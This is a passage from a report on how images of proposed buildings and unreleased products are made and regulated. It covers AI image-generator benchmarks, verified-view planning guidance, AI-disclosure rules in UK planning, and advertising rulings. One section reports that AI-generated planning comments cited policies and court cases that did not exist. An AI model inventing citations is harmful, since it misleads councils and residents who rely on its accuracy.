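In *Designing streetscapes from street-view imagery using diffusion models*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a system that works from a plan. They trained a diffusion model on street views of Chicago and Orlando. For each test image, they gave the model the outline of the road in a real photograph and a text listing how much of the view was road, building, tree and sky. They measured how much each element in the generated image overlapped with the same element in the photograph, on a scale where 1 is a perfect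 match.

| Element | Orlando, text only | Orlando, with road outline | Chicago, text only | Chicago, with road outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Buildings | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The model placed roads far more accurately than buildings, as expected, since it had no outline of the buildings. When the text and the outline disagreed, the image matched the outline. Raising the requested share of road from about 6% to 36% barely changed the road. Someone who needs the right shape is therefore better off supplying a drawing than relying on a description.

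Naming a street does not reliably make an image generator depict it accurately. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026) had six openly available generators make pictures of 112 street blocks in 25 cities, then tested whether each picture could be matched to its own block among others nearby. Accuracy was 0.399 for generated pictures and 0.855 for real photographs. A generated picture of a proposed building on a named street may therefore surround it with a plausible street that isn't the real one.

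Scale is also unreliable in generated images. *GenScale* (Li, Whitton et al., 2026) tested whether seven generators could show familiar objects together at plausible relative sizes, within roughly 20% of the right ratio. The best model, Nano Banana 2, did so for 56.5% of pairs. All the models tended to shrink large objects and enlarge small ones. The study did not test buildings, but if the same bias applies to them, a generated tower could look less imposing than the real one.

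The researchers also asked image-editing models to correct pictures with the wrong scale. By their measure, about 20% of these pictures had plausible sizes before editing. GPT-Image-2 raised this to 66% when the researchers told it which object to resize and by how much, but only to 40% when it had to find the error itself.

Editing a photograph of the real site should preserve more of the surroundings, but AI models sometimes alter parts they should leave alone. In a benchmark of 200 image pairs, *GeoEdit* (2026) found that Flux-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit noticeably changed the surroundings. *TexEditor* (2026) tested edits that should change only an object's surface. On its main benchmark, Nano Banana scored 0.584 for preserving structure and the newer Nano Banana Pro scored 0.801, so this weakness is shrinking. But *Banana100* (2026) found that even Nano Banana Pro almost always cropped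 an image when asked only to reproduce it, which could remove the house next door from a picture of a proposed building.

Some developers of editing systems now check for such changes automatically. *From Pixels to Policy* (2026) describes a system that edits street photographs and has an AI judge mark down any edit that removes or badly distorts roads, buildings, vehicles, utility poles or wires. The method in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) rejects edits unless they keep the place recognisable and change only the intended area. Checks like these could catch an editor that deletes a tram line, but they compare the edited picture only with the original photograph, so they would not detect that the photographer had stood where a hedge hid the turbines.

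## What do planning authorities require of pictures of proposals?

In *Guidance for Crystal Ball Gazers* (2001), Stephen Sheppard proposed a code of ethics with six principles for people who make pictures of future landscapes. Planning authorities now have detailed rules that address many of the same issues, although the strictest apply only to pictures used as formal evidence.

| Principle | What the maker should do | Example for a six-storey block |
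|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Show the expected appearance without distortion, at least for the features people are judging | Get the height, width and position right |
| Representativeness | Show the typical and important views and conditions, including bad ones | Add a winter view from the neighbours' side |
| Visual clarity | Make the content easy to make out | Print the picture large enough to show the windows |
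| Interest | Hold the audience's attention without dazzling it | Include some street life but no swooping film |
| Legitimacy | Follow a documented procedure and disclose assumptions and uncertainty | Note that the brick is provisional |
| Access to visual information | Give the public the pictures and the supporting information in several forms | Put prints in the library and files online before the hearing |

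Representativeness rules out pictures that are accurate but flattering, such as one that shows a correctly drawn building on the best afternoon of the year. Legitimacy matters because outsiders cannot check a picture's accuracy unless they know how it was made.

The code was only a proposal, and three years later Lewis, Sheppard and Sutherland (2004) observed in *Computer-based visualization of forest management* that few standards existed for such pictures. They compared several techniques, including photomontages in which an artist painted the proposed change onto a photograph of the site. The public and decision-makers tended to believe these montages, although their accuracy depended heavily on the artist's judgement. An AI edit of a site photograph also looks realistic and may be inaccurate, and there may be no artist to explain the choices.

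### How to make a verified view

A verified view lets other people check that a proposed building appears in the right place and at the right size. The main British guidance is the Landscape Institute's *Visual Representation of Development Proposals* (2019), from the professional body for landscape architects. For the six-storey block, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The developer agrees the viewpoints with the planning authority. At each one, a photographer levels a camera with a fixed 50 mm lens on a tripod and records the time, direction and height. The photographer also takes a picture of the tripod so that others can find the spot.
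2. A surveyor measures the position of the camera and of fixed control points in the view, such as the corner of a roof, to within centimetres.
3. A visualiser builds a 3D model of the block from the drawings and places it in the same map coordinates as the control points.
4. The visualiser sets up a virtual camera in the software, with the position, direction and field of view of the real one. If the match is good, the control points in the model line up with those in the photograph.
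5. The visualiser lights the model to match the photograph and combines the two, hiding any part of the block that stands behind existing trees or houses.
6. The developer submits the result with the original photograph, an outline version at the same size, and a method statement that lists the equipment, data, software and procedures.

The survey matters most for nearby objects. If the camera is one metre from its recorded position, an object 10 metres away shifts by 5.7 degrees in the view, but one a kilometre away shifts by less than 0.06 degrees. The institute compared ways of locating the corner of a war memorial in York. Phones and other GPS devices were between about 2 and 8 metres out, whereas aerial photographs were accurate to within a metre. An ordinary GPS reading is usually good enough for a picture of a distant wind farm, but a picture of a tight city corner may need a proper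 survey.

The virtual camera can also introduce errors. A 50 mm lens nominally takes in 39.6 degrees from left to right, but the actual angle can be from 37 to 42 degrees. A visualiser who relies on the nominal angle could draw the block about 7% too small or too large.

Verification cannot confirm everything in the picture, such as whether the developer will use brick or whether the shops will find tenants. However, starting from a real photograph should prevent many of the omissions that Downes and Lange found in Sheffield and Dublin, because a tram line in front of the camera will appear in the picture unless somebody removes it.

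The guidance could still favour some schemes. The institute tells photographers to work in good, clear weather where possible and to avoid foreground clutter. Clear air makes a wind farm most visible, which works against the developer. But good weather adds to the appeal of a plaza or a row of shops, and the "clutter" may include railings and bins that people will see every day. The institute partly offsets this by recommending pictures that show the greatest likely effect, such as winter views, when the timetable allows.

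Many proposals do not need a verified view, because the Landscape Institute recommends matching the effort to the likely impact. An annotated photograph may be enough for a single house, even in a protected landscape, while a tower block near important views needs a verified view. The guidance, which the institute has been reviewing since January 2024, predates today's text-to-image generators and has no rules for them.

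### How a lens changes the size of a building

A photographer can halve the size of a building in a picture just by changing the lens. The sensor of a full-frame camera is 36 mm wide. If a building faces the camera, the share of the picture's width that it fills is:

share = (focal length × width of building) ÷ (36 mm × distance)

A building 20 m wide and 250 m away fills (50 × 20) ÷ (36 × 250), or about 11%, of the frame's width with a 50 mm lens, and about 5% with a 24 mm lens. The table also shows the effect on a print 390 mm wide, the institute's standard size for a single A3 sheet.

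| Focal length | Width of scene at 250 m | Share of picture | Width of building on print | Correct viewing distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 mm | 375 m | 5.3% | 21 mm | 26 cm |
| 50 mm | 180 m | 11.1% | 43 mm | 54 cm |
| 75 mm | 120 m | 16.7% | 65 mm | 81 cm |

Both lenses give correct perspective, and the middle 48% of the 24 mm photograph shows the same width of scene as the 50 mm one. But a viewer would have to hold the 24 mm print 26 cm away to see the building at its true apparent size. At arm's length, about 54 cm, the building looks half as large as it should.

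By this arithmetic, the 50 mm print is correct at arm's length, but most people in the Stirling study still thought the 50 mm photograph understated size. In 2014, Scottish Natural Heritage adopted a longer focal length, equivalent to 75 mm, which a visualiser achieves by cropping a 50 mm photograph and enlarging it to 150%. The Landscape Institute supports this for wind farms, but its own research in several cities suggested that an enlargement of about 125% works better in towns.

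A 50 mm lens cannot fit a tall building in the frame from across the street. In such cases, the institute allows a wider lens if the maker explains the choice and the authority agrees to it.

These precautions work less well on screens. If a neighbour opens the 50 mm picture on a phone, where it is 14 cm wide, and holds the phone 35 cm away, the building looks little more than half as large as it would from the real viewpoint. The institute warns that a picture gives a reliable sense of scale only when printed at the specified size, but many people see only the files on a council's website.

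Residents can use the formula to check a developer's picture if nobody has cropped it. The drawings give the width of the building, a map gives the distance, and the method statement gives the lens. If the block should fill 11% of the picture but fills only 7%, something is wrong. This check does not work on a picture generated from a text prompt, because there is no real camera or distance. It can also fail on an AI edit of a real photograph if the model crops the frame, as Nano Banana Pro often did in tests.

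### Rules in London, Scotland and New South Wales

The Greater London Authority's *London View Management Framework* (2012) protects important views, such as the one from Parliament Hill to St Paul's Cathedral. It defines four levels of "accurate visual representation", its term for a verified view:

- Level 0 shows the location and size of the proposal, for example as a tinted shape on a photograph.
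- Level 1 also shows how much of it people would be able to see.
- Level 2 adds the architectural form, for example with plain shading.
- Level 3 adds the materials, for example in a photorealistic picture.

The Greater London Authority advises assessors to request only the level of complexity they need for each viewpoint, because more complex pictures take longer and cost more. At every level, the developer must supply a method statement that non-specialists can understand. Some boroughs require such pictures in certain cases. For instance, Camden Council's *Adoption of revised local area requirements* requires verified montages in assessments under the framework.

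The lower levels let a developer leave questions open. For example, a developer who has settled a building's shape but not its materials can submit a level 2 picture, and viewers are unlikely to take its plain grey shading as a promise to use brick. A text-to-image generator, however, will usually produce a picture that looks like level 3.

Scottish Natural Heritage's *Visual Representation of Wind Farms* (2017) is more prescriptive. Its standards still apply to every wind farm application that requires an environmental impact assessment, according to *Visual representation of wind farms* from NatureScot, as the agency is now called. A planning authority can ask for the original camera data and use a template to check that the developer cropped and enlarged the photograph correctly.

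The Scottish guidance also requires developers to label draft pictures clearly, because the design may change before they apply for permission. The agency recommends that public exhibitions display a standard text on the limits of such pictures. Developers must also map where the turbines might be visible. The agency tells them to err on the side of showing too much visibility, and the maps usually ignore trees and buildings that might block the view. The agency did not accept computer animation as a replacement for printed pictures, partly because animation is difficult to verify, a problem that AI-generated video shares.

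The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, Australia's *Use of Photomontages and Visualisation Tools* (2024) applies to pictures that experts submit as evidence in planning appeals. With each picture, the expert must include an unaltered photograph of the site, a plan showing the camera position, and a wire frame or block model of the development laid over the photograph. The expert must also give details of the survey data and camera, explain the choice of view, and disclose any editing.

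For photorealistic pictures, the expert should also provide the data for an identical virtual camera, match the conditions in the original photograph, and name the software. The court's policy defines a photomontage as any visual means of depicting development plans and applies the same principles to new technology, so it would cover an AI picture. A picture generated from a text prompt alone would fail these requirements. A visualiser might still be able to use AI to add surface textures to a correctly matched model if they disclosed it and the textures followed the plans.

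### Illustrative pictures and approved drawings

Developers also make pictures for brochures, exhibitions and the more promotional parts of a planning application. The Landscape Institute's technical guidance does not cover these illustrative pictures, which may show the essence of a scheme from any viewpoint, including a bird's-eye view. *Presenting information on landscape and visual effects*, a chapter of the profession's 2013 handbook, allows them to be less accurate than formal photomontages as long as they represent the proposal fairly. Because the two kinds can look alike, the handbook says it is vital that everyone involved understands the difference.

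The difference also affects what a developer has to build. When an English council grants full planning permission, it normally attaches a condition that lists the approved drawings, and it can take enforcement action if the developer departs from them. Illustrative pictures are not usually on the list, so if one shows brick but the approved documents leave the material open, neighbours generally cannot insist on brick. An outline application asks the council to approve a scheme in principle before the details, so its illustrative pictures may show a building that nobody has fully designed.

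An illustrative picture may still influence the decision. Lewis and colleagues note that relatively few people can look at a map and visualise the landscape it represents. Councillors and neighbours may therefore pay more attention to the picture than to the drawings that bind the developer. A council that approves a scheme because it likes the brick in the picture should make brick a condition of the permission.

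### Declaring the use of AI

Planning bodies in Britain have begun to ask people to disclose their use of AI. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, first published in 2024 and updated in February 2026, covers the agency's appeals and other cases in England and Wales. Anyone who deliberately uses AI to generate or alter an image or video has to declare it. They must identify the parts they made with AI, explain how they made them, describe their checks, and take responsibility for the accuracy of the content. A short statement in a covering letter is enough.

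The Inspectorate also cautions against using AI for cartoons or "exaggerated illustrations of a proposal". Improper use may count as unreasonable behaviour, which can lead to an order to pay costs. The guidance does not define "exaggerated". An objector who shows a tower at twice its proposed height is clearly exaggerating. A developer who surrounds the tower with trees that would take thirty years to grow is also exaggerating, but such pictures are so common that people may not notice.

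One of the sample declarations is from a planning agent who used AI to generate a picture of a proposed extension. The agent says the picture is for illustrative purposes only, but also calls it "an accurate illustrative representation". This combines two descriptions that the landscape profession tries to keep separate. An inspector would learn that the picture came from AI and that a professional had checked it, but not the viewpoint, which drawings the AI system had received, or which details it had invented.

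In June 2026 Planning and Environment Decisions Wales (PEDW), which decides planning appeals, published stricter guidance. PEDW's *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026) forbids using AI or any other tool to alter images submitted as evidence, unless the changes are declared and help the inspector understand the evidence. Read literally, this also covers conventional photomontages, but a verified view with a method statement should qualify for the exception. The ban does not clearly cover a picture that AI generated from scratch, though the person submitting it is still responsible for its accuracy.

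Highland Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, last updated in the same month, applies to planning applications in the north of Scotland. Its rules resemble the Inspectorate's, except that people also have to name the tool they used.

| | Planning Inspectorate | PEDW | Highland Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to declare about an image | Which parts involved AI, and how | Any alterations, by AI or otherwise | Which parts AI generated or changed |
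| Name of the AI tool | Not required | Not required, and not acceptable as a source | Required |
| Original source of the information | Not required | Required, with a link | Not required |
| Possible consequences | An award of costs for improper use | The inspector disregards undeclared alterations and may award costs | Non-disclosure may affect how the council assesses the submission |

The name of the tool is of limited use, since a planning officer who knows that a picture came from ChatGPT still does not know whether the developer uploaded detailed drawings or typed one sentence. PEDW's request for the original source is more helpful because it could lead the inspector to the plans behind the picture. A declaration would be more useful still if it listed the drawings and photographs that the person gave the AI system and the main details that came from neither.

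These disclosure rules are also much less demanding than the standards for formal photomontages. Highland Council's *Visualisation standards for wind energy developments* (2016) include sections on image verification, computer modelling and page layout. The council's AI declaration does not replace those standards, but an applicant for a small scheme outside their scope might submit an AI picture with only a few sentences of explanation.

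Objectors have the same duty as developers to declare their use of AI. The Inspectorate's guidance covers "interested parties", which includes local residents, and Highland Council gives a sample statement for a member of the public who used AI to comment on an application. PEDW warns that people may have to answer questions about their submissions at a hearing, including under cross-examination, and may have to pay costs if their evidence is inaccurate. A resident who submits an AI picture of a tower looming over a school therefore has to say that it was made with AI, just as the developer would for a flattering picture of the same tower.

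A declaration takes a few minutes, but a verified view requires a survey and a 3D model. The developer may already have both, while a resident would have to pay for them or persuade the developer to share the files. If authorities accepted only verified views, they would keep out some misleading pictures from objectors but also make it harder for residents to challenge the developer's choice of viewpoint. A fairer arrangement, based on Sheppard's principle of access, would be for the developer to publish the model and survey data so that others can make their own views. None of these rules applies to a picture posted only on social media, even if many residents see it before they write to the council.

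### Guidelines written for AI systems

The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* are unusual because they address the AI systems themselves. The service, which supports councils in England, wrote them after councils reported a growing number of AI-generated comments on planning applications. Some were far too long or cited policies and court cases that did not exist.

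Under the guidelines, an AI system that helps someone write a comment on an application should first ask for the site address, the application type and the reference number. It should then separate fact (the wording of a policy), interpretation (how the policy applies) and opinion (the user's concerns). It must never invent a policy or a court case, and if it is unsure of a reference, it should say that it cannot confirm it. The comment should be 800 to 1,000 words long, with a footer stating that AI assisted and that the user should check the content. The AI system should not encourage bad-faith objections or automated mass submissions.

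The service can only encourage AI companies to comply. Councils can download the guidelines, add local policies, and use them to direct people and AI systems to the right documents. But the guidelines cannot influence a chatbot that never receives them, and the service has not published any test of whether they change what chatbots write.

The guidelines cover text and do not mention pictures. Their separation of fact, interpretation and opinion would be harder to apply to a generated street view, where the existing bungalow, the planned façade and the invented shoppers look equally real. A plain block laid over an unaltered photograph, as in London's lower levels, would at least show viewers which part is the proposal.

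## What do advertising rules require of pictures of unbuilt homes and unreleased products?

A developer who gives the council a verified view of a new block can still put a more flattering picture in the sales brochure. Planning rules hardly apply to the brochure, but advertising rules do. Whether a picture complies with them depends on how an ordinary buyer would understand it and whether the seller had evidence for it. The advertising rules set no requirements for lenses or camera positions.

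### The tests in America and Britain

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive trade practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that an advertisement is deceptive if it contains a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point. The agency does not need to prove that the advertisement fooled anyone.

In Britain, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the advertising code and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints. Under the code's section on *Misleading advertising*, the ASA considers an ad's likely effect on consumers, regardless of what the marketer intended. The ASA also considers the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair commercial practices replaced older regulations in April 2025. Advertisers must not leave out information the average consumer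 needs to make an informed "transactional decision", such as whether to buy.

Both regulators judge an advertisement by its overall impression. The FTC, quoting a court, looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so a developer cannot defend a rendering by showing that each wall and window is accurate. If reasonable people could understand an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it misleads only a significant minority. This matters for photorealistic renderings because some buyers will treat them as a rough idea and others as a specification.

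Sellers are not responsible for every misunderstanding. In the FTC's example, a baker can use the name "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark. The agency also considers the audience, so a rendering might be acceptable when aimed at professional property investors but misleading when aimed at first-time buyers.

The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, along with information about a product's central characteristics, cost or safety. In less obvious cases it may look for evidence, such as higher prices for products with the advertised feature. It takes consumers' preferences as given, so if buyers want real brick, a developer who shows brick but uses panels cannot defend the picture by arguing that panels keep the rain out equally well.

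Sellers also need evidence before they advertise. The FTC (1984) requires a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim, including an implied one. The amount of evidence needed depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of checking it, and what experts consider reasonable. The British code similarly requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence before publishing claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective.

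An earlier section described a developer who advertised full shops without a survey or any tenants, and by luck every shop opened. If the advertisement was aimed at people buying the flats, the developer would probably still have broken the American rule. Under the FTC's policy, later evidence that a claim is true may persuade the agency not to bring a case, but it does not excuse an advertiser who had no evidence when making the claim.

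The FTC expects firms to recognise the reasonable interpretations of their advertisements and to have evidence for these implied claims as well as the express ones. This is demanding for anyone who advertises with a generated picture, because a seller who types a one-sentence prompt may publish dozens of details without having thought about them. If the picture shows a balcony that the home will not have, saying that the AI added it would be a poor defence.

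Advertisers in the UK and the US may use obvious exaggeration, or puffery, if ordinary consumers would not take it seriously. The ASA advises that this is likely to depend on the context and the product. The FTC once refused to accept "electronic miracle" as puffery for a television antenna, because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. In South Africa, Daily Investor's *Important court ruling for South Africans who want to buy a home* describes a High Court decision that words such as "beautiful" and "stunning" in a property advertisement are not guarantees. Pictures leave less room for this defence because they show specific features, such as a marble worktop, whereas whether a kitchen is "stunning" is a matter of opinion.

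### A real bathroom and an imaginary one

In 2012 the ASA considered a page on the housebuilder Taylor Wimpey's website that advertised new flats at a "from" price. One photograph showed a bathroom with tiled bath panels and chrome finishes, captioned "Image from actual show home". The caption was true, but the advertised price did not include those finishes. Some of the tiling was not in the upgrade packages either, and buyers had to request it specially.

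Taylor Wimpey argued that every home was nearly bespoke, that a show home could only be representative, and that the word "from" indicated to buyers that the price might rise. It offered to add a note describing the photograph as "representative only" and directing people to the sales staff.

The ASA upheld the complaint. It thought buyers would realise that the towels and a decorative pot were there for display, but would expect the panels and chrome at the advertised price. They would probably take the caption to mean that the layout of other flats might differ. The proposed note would not have solved the problem, because the advertised price would still not have applied to the bathroom shown.

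The ASA suggested that Taylor Wimpey either state the cost of the bathroom shown, or show the standard bathroom in a digitally altered photograph or a mock-up. The regulator would therefore accept an invented picture in place of a genuine photograph, because the invented one would better represent what people were buying. An AI picture could serve the same purpose if the seller gave the system the standard specification and checked the result against it.

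CAP later used the ruling in its advice on new-build and off-plan homes, which buyers agree to purchase before they are finished. CAP says a developer with no picture of the standard home may show one with optional upgrades if the price begins with "from" and a note beside the image reads "image includes optional upgrades at additional cost". The note must be as prominent as the price. If the developer knows the extra cost, the advertisement should give it, for example "from £90,000, home shown £95,000".

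This wording is more useful than Taylor Wimpey's "representative only" because it identifies what differs and, where possible, by how much. The advice does not bind the ASA. It also assumes that buyers can pay for the upgrades, so it would not cover a picture of a balcony that the developer does not intend to offer.

### Homes in the wrong place, or not yet permitted

A television advertisement in July 2016 invited viewers to an open weekend at Little London Park, a development of bungalows near Lincoln. The homes on screen were at another site, in Cambridgeshire. The owner, Birch's Group, replied that customers could order the same models at either site and that nothing in the background identified the location.

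The ASA accepted that people could buy the homes shown, but upheld the complaint because viewers would expect to find both featured models at the open weekend and only one was there. The missing model was larger, with bigger windows and a large triangular roof over the entrance, and the ASA thought it might influence someone's decision to make the trip. The decision does not rule out pictures from another site, which may represent the product fairly if they show an identical home and the advertisement does not imply that the home is ready to visit.

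Redrow Homes made a more basic mistake by advertising homes that might never be built. Its website showed two houses and advertised "2, 3, 4 & 5 bedroom homes now available" at a development near Cheltenham, although the text over the picture said the development was "coming soon". Property Industry Eye's *Developer in hot water after advertising the homes that weren't* reports that Redrow had applied to build 376 homes but did not have planning permission. The company said it expected permission soon and produced a document in which the local councils had allocated the land for housing.

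The ASA banned Redrow's advertisement in May 2015 (Mortgage Solutions, *Redrow Homes ad banned by regulator*, 2015). It decided that readers would assume the development had planning permission, and that this could affect whether they registered their interest. Registering commits a buyer to very little, so the ruling shows that an advertisement can be misleading well before anyone pays a deposit. Redrow had some evidence that the homes would be built, but its wording implied much more certainty than the evidence supported. A label such as "planning permission not yet granted" would have addressed the problem more directly than any change to the houses in the picture.

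### The missing neighbours in Cape Town

Aview Properties advertised a planned development in the Cape Town suburb of Bishopscourt with an image showing it surrounded by trees. A neighbour complained that Aview had edited out the houses next door. Bizcommunity's *Debate over artistic freedom as ARB orders withdrawal of property ad* reports that Aview said the picture was clearly an artist's impression and compared it to a commercial in which raindrops turn into Jelly Tots, a brand of sweets. It added that buyers would receive binding documents with the actual layout and that it encouraged them to visit the site.

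South Africa's Advertising Regulatory Board (ARB) ordered Aview to withdraw an advertisement that showed a house alone among trees. A buyer could reasonably believe such an image, unlike an obvious fantasy such as sweets falling from the sky. The board found that the image gave a false impression of seclusion in a densely populated area, and that disclosure in a later contract could not correct expectations the advertisement had already created.

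The decision is significant because Aview had changed nothing about the building it was selling. It had left out the neighbouring houses, much as the promotional pictures Downes and Lange found in Sheffield and Dublin left out tram lines and traffic. Surroundings can be as material to a buyer as the building, especially when privacy is part of the appeal. The board also seems right not to have relied on the site visit. A visit would reveal the houses, but some buyers might commit money or time before making one, and others might assume the developer would clear the surrounding land.

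### A terrace that nobody could build

The most detailed of these decisions comes from a court. In April 2017 Walter and Nina Ripani signed a conditional contract to buy an unbuilt A$9.58 million flat in Melbourne. The developer, Century Legend, had promoted it with a "hero render" in which the living room opened onto a roof terrace through a wide gap with no step. The Ripanis assumed the gap would be about 12 metres wide.

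The Federal Court of Australia's *Century Legend Pty Ltd v Ripani* (2022) records that wind loads and building standards limited the opening to about 3.4 metres. The developer already knew this, because its architect had warned in October 2016, months before the Ripanis signed, that the render was misleading.

Century Legend argued that the picture had no dimensions, carried the words "Artist Impression", and came with disclaimers. The trial judge rejected these arguments. The Federal Court of Australia's *Ripani v Century Legend Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2023) lists the three claims that the judge found in the picture:

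- The finished flat would match the render, including the open flow between inside and outside.
- In March 2017 the developer intended to build it that way.
- Existing building methods could achieve the design.

The first claim concerns the future, but the other two were about the developer's plans and what could be built at the time, so the court could assess them without waiting for the building. This is a practical answer to the argument that nobody can call a picture of the future false.

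The disclaimers failed partly because they were vague. According to Marshalls & Dent & Wilmoth Lawyers, one was in small type on page 96 of the brochure, and the judge considered it "meaningless" even to someone who read it. REIQ's *How a render was misleading* quotes the judge's reasoning that an image conveys meaning "holistically", whether or not it is an artist's impression. A buyer who reads the words "artist's impression" learns that someone made the picture up, which is already obvious, but not that the main attraction is impossible.

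The trial judge cancelled the contract in March 2022, but the developer partly won its appeal that November. An interior designer, Kate Hart, had testified that she told the Ripanis in mid-2017 that the opening could be only three or four metres wide. The appeal judges found that the trial judge had made errors in rejecting her evidence. They left in place the finding that the render was misleading and ordered a new trial on whether the couple still relied on it when the contract became unconditional in August 2017.

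As the appeal shows, a buyer who learns the truth in a frank conversation after the advertisement, but before committing, may no longer be entitled to cancel. That conversation does not make the original picture acceptable, and a regulator such as the ARB can still order its withdrawal. *Tell 'em they're dreaming!*, written by the law firm Clayton Utz before the appeal, calls the case an extreme example because there was evidence of deliberate conduct and the false feature was central to the purchase. A minor error, such as the wrong door handles in a rendering, would be a much weaker reason to cancel a contract. Clayton Utz still advises developers to identify artist's impressions and include suitable disclaimers.

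### Sandpaper, Plexiglas and proof

Product advertisers often use mock-ups, and the leading American decision on them concerns a shaving cream. Colgate-Palmolive's television commercials appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper clean moments after someone applied the cream, but the "sandpaper" was Plexiglas covered with loose sand. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1963) recounted that coarse sandpaper had to soak for about an hour before it could be shaved, and that even fine sandpaper could not be shaved immediately.

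The FTC's first order could have banned nearly all undisclosed mock-ups, except those used purely as background. The appeals court thought this went too far. The agency then narrowed the order to tests, experiments and demonstrations that advertisers presented as actual proof of a claim, but that proved nothing because they used an undisclosed mock-up.

The appeals court also rejected the narrower order, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965). The Court held that presenting a simulation to viewers as a real test is materially deceptive, even if the product can do what the advertiser claims, because viewers who believe they have seen the test themselves may be more willing to buy than those who have only the company's word.

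The narrower order still let advertisers use props that weren't offered as proof of a product's qualities, such as a plastic loaf on a breakfast table in a commercial for plates. The same loaf would be a problem in a bread commercial that used it to show how soft the crumb was.

The distinction applies well to generated video. A company could use AI to place its new headphones on a beach at sunset without claiming anything about their performance. But if it generates what looks like a recording of the headphones instantly translating a conversation, viewers will take the clip as evidence that the feature works, when the AI has only illustrated the company's request. Under the Court's reasoning, the company could not defend the clip by showing that the finished headphones work. It would need to film a real test or make clear that the clip is a simulation.

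This problem is acute in crowdfunding because backers often pay before a product exists. In 2012 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter banned photorealistic renderings and simulated demonstrations from hardware and product design projects. Creators had to show photographs of the actual prototype, doing only what it could already do. Kickstarter's rule is stricter than the advertising rules, which allow a rendering that gives a fair impression. It is also easier to enforce, because a reviewer can ask for a prototype instead of judging what backers would infer from a picture. But it disadvantages designers who have a sound idea and cannot yet afford to build a prototype.

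### Apple's unreleased Siri

In June 2024 Apple presented a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), it then advertised the assistant when it launched the iPhone 16 that September. The new Siri was supposed to understand what was on the screen, draw on personal context and act across apps, but none of those abilities was ready. In March 2025 Apple told customers that the abilities would arrive later.

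The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the US advertising industry's system of self-regulation, examined Apple's campaign. *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (BBB National Programs, 2025) reports that Apple's web page put "Available Now" above descriptions of many features, including some released in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. Footnotes explained the timing, but NAD found them neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim. It recommended that Apple change or drop the claims, even though most of the features were available by then.

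Apple permanently withdrew its "More Personal Siri" video during the inquiry, so NAD did not rule on whether the video's demonstration was misleading. Apple said it disagreed with the findings about features that were already available but would follow the recommendations.

The plaintiffs in a class action made a similar argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that Apple had agreed to pay $250 million to settle, with individual payments of up to $95. Apple did not admit wrongdoing, and no court decided whether its advertising had been deceptive. According to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*, Apple argued that its marketing accurately reflected a phased rollout and that nearly two dozen features were already available.

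Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs commissioned a consumer survey, which attributed 5.5% of the phone's price to the promised Siri. Applied to about 37 million devices at an average of roughly $1,110, this came to about $2.26 billion. The settlement was around 11% of that figure. The survey came from one side in a lawsuit and nobody tested it at trial, so 5.5% is not a reliable estimate of what the advertising was worth. It still shows how a claim about an unreleased feature could be material even when customers also want the camera and the battery.

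Apple also argued that any damages would disappear once it delivered the features. This argument has some merit for a customer who kept the phone and eventually got the assistant. But that customer still paid early, with less information than they thought they had, and someone who sold the phone before the update would never have received the feature. The FTC's evidence rule also weighs against Apple's argument, because a seller needs support for a claim when making it. The rule doesn't settle whether a buyer is owed money after late delivery, and the settlement left that question open.

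An edited demonstration video can show real results and still give viewers a false idea of how quickly or how often the product achieves them. Google unlisted a demonstration video of its Gemini model after an inquiry from the National Advertising Division (NAD), according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The firm warns companies about selecting prompts, showing the best of many outputs and editing response times.

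American regulators have acted on AI advertising mainly over claims about what AI products can do. In one FTC case that Loeb & Loeb describe, Workado advertised an AI-text detector as more than 98% accurate, but testing put its accuracy at 53%. In September 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency had "repeatedly" used its powers against false claims about AI products. None of the eight FTC cases on the firm's list was about an AI-generated picture of a product or home. Such pictures are still regulated, because the FTC's evidence rule covers claims "however conveyed" and the British code does not exempt images made by AI. Some places also have separate disclosure laws for altered listing photographs.

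### Mood and features

The decisions all allow a seller to idealise the mood of a picture, but not a feature that a buyer would rely on. The ASA had no objection to towels in Taylor Wimpey's bathroom, and the ARB accepted that advertising can be fanciful. Both bodies objected when a picture misrepresented what a buyer would get or where it would be.

This works only if "feature" is understood broadly. Redrow's buyers would rely on the development having permission, and visitors to Little London Park would rely on finding a particular model there. In the Colgate-Palmolive case, viewers relied on the demonstration being real. A seller who checks only a product's dimensions would miss all three.

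The mood of a picture can also amount to a claim about a feature, as in the earlier example of warm light on a shaded pavement. In an advertisement for a flat, buyers may infer from evening light which way the living room faces.

Regulators often decide what buyers would understand without surveying them. The ASA's reasoning about towels and chrome sounds right, but the ruling cites no survey of people looking for flats. Taylor Wimpey thought buyers were used to base prices and would find more detail confusing, and it could have been right. The FTC does not generally require outside evidence about how consumers interpret an advertisement. This makes the rules quick to apply, but an auditor who used them to score thousands of AI pictures would need better evidence about what people infer.

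These rules also leave out much of the subject because they protect buyers from sellers. They may offer little help to a neighbour deciding whether to object to the six-storey block, who is not buying anything, or to people who see a campaigner's picture of an imaginary street, since the campaigner is not usually selling anything. Political advertising is a separate matter. The reasoning behind the rules can still be useful where the law does not apply, because a neighbour who gives up a chance to object has relied on a picture much as a buyer does.

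### A view that will disappear

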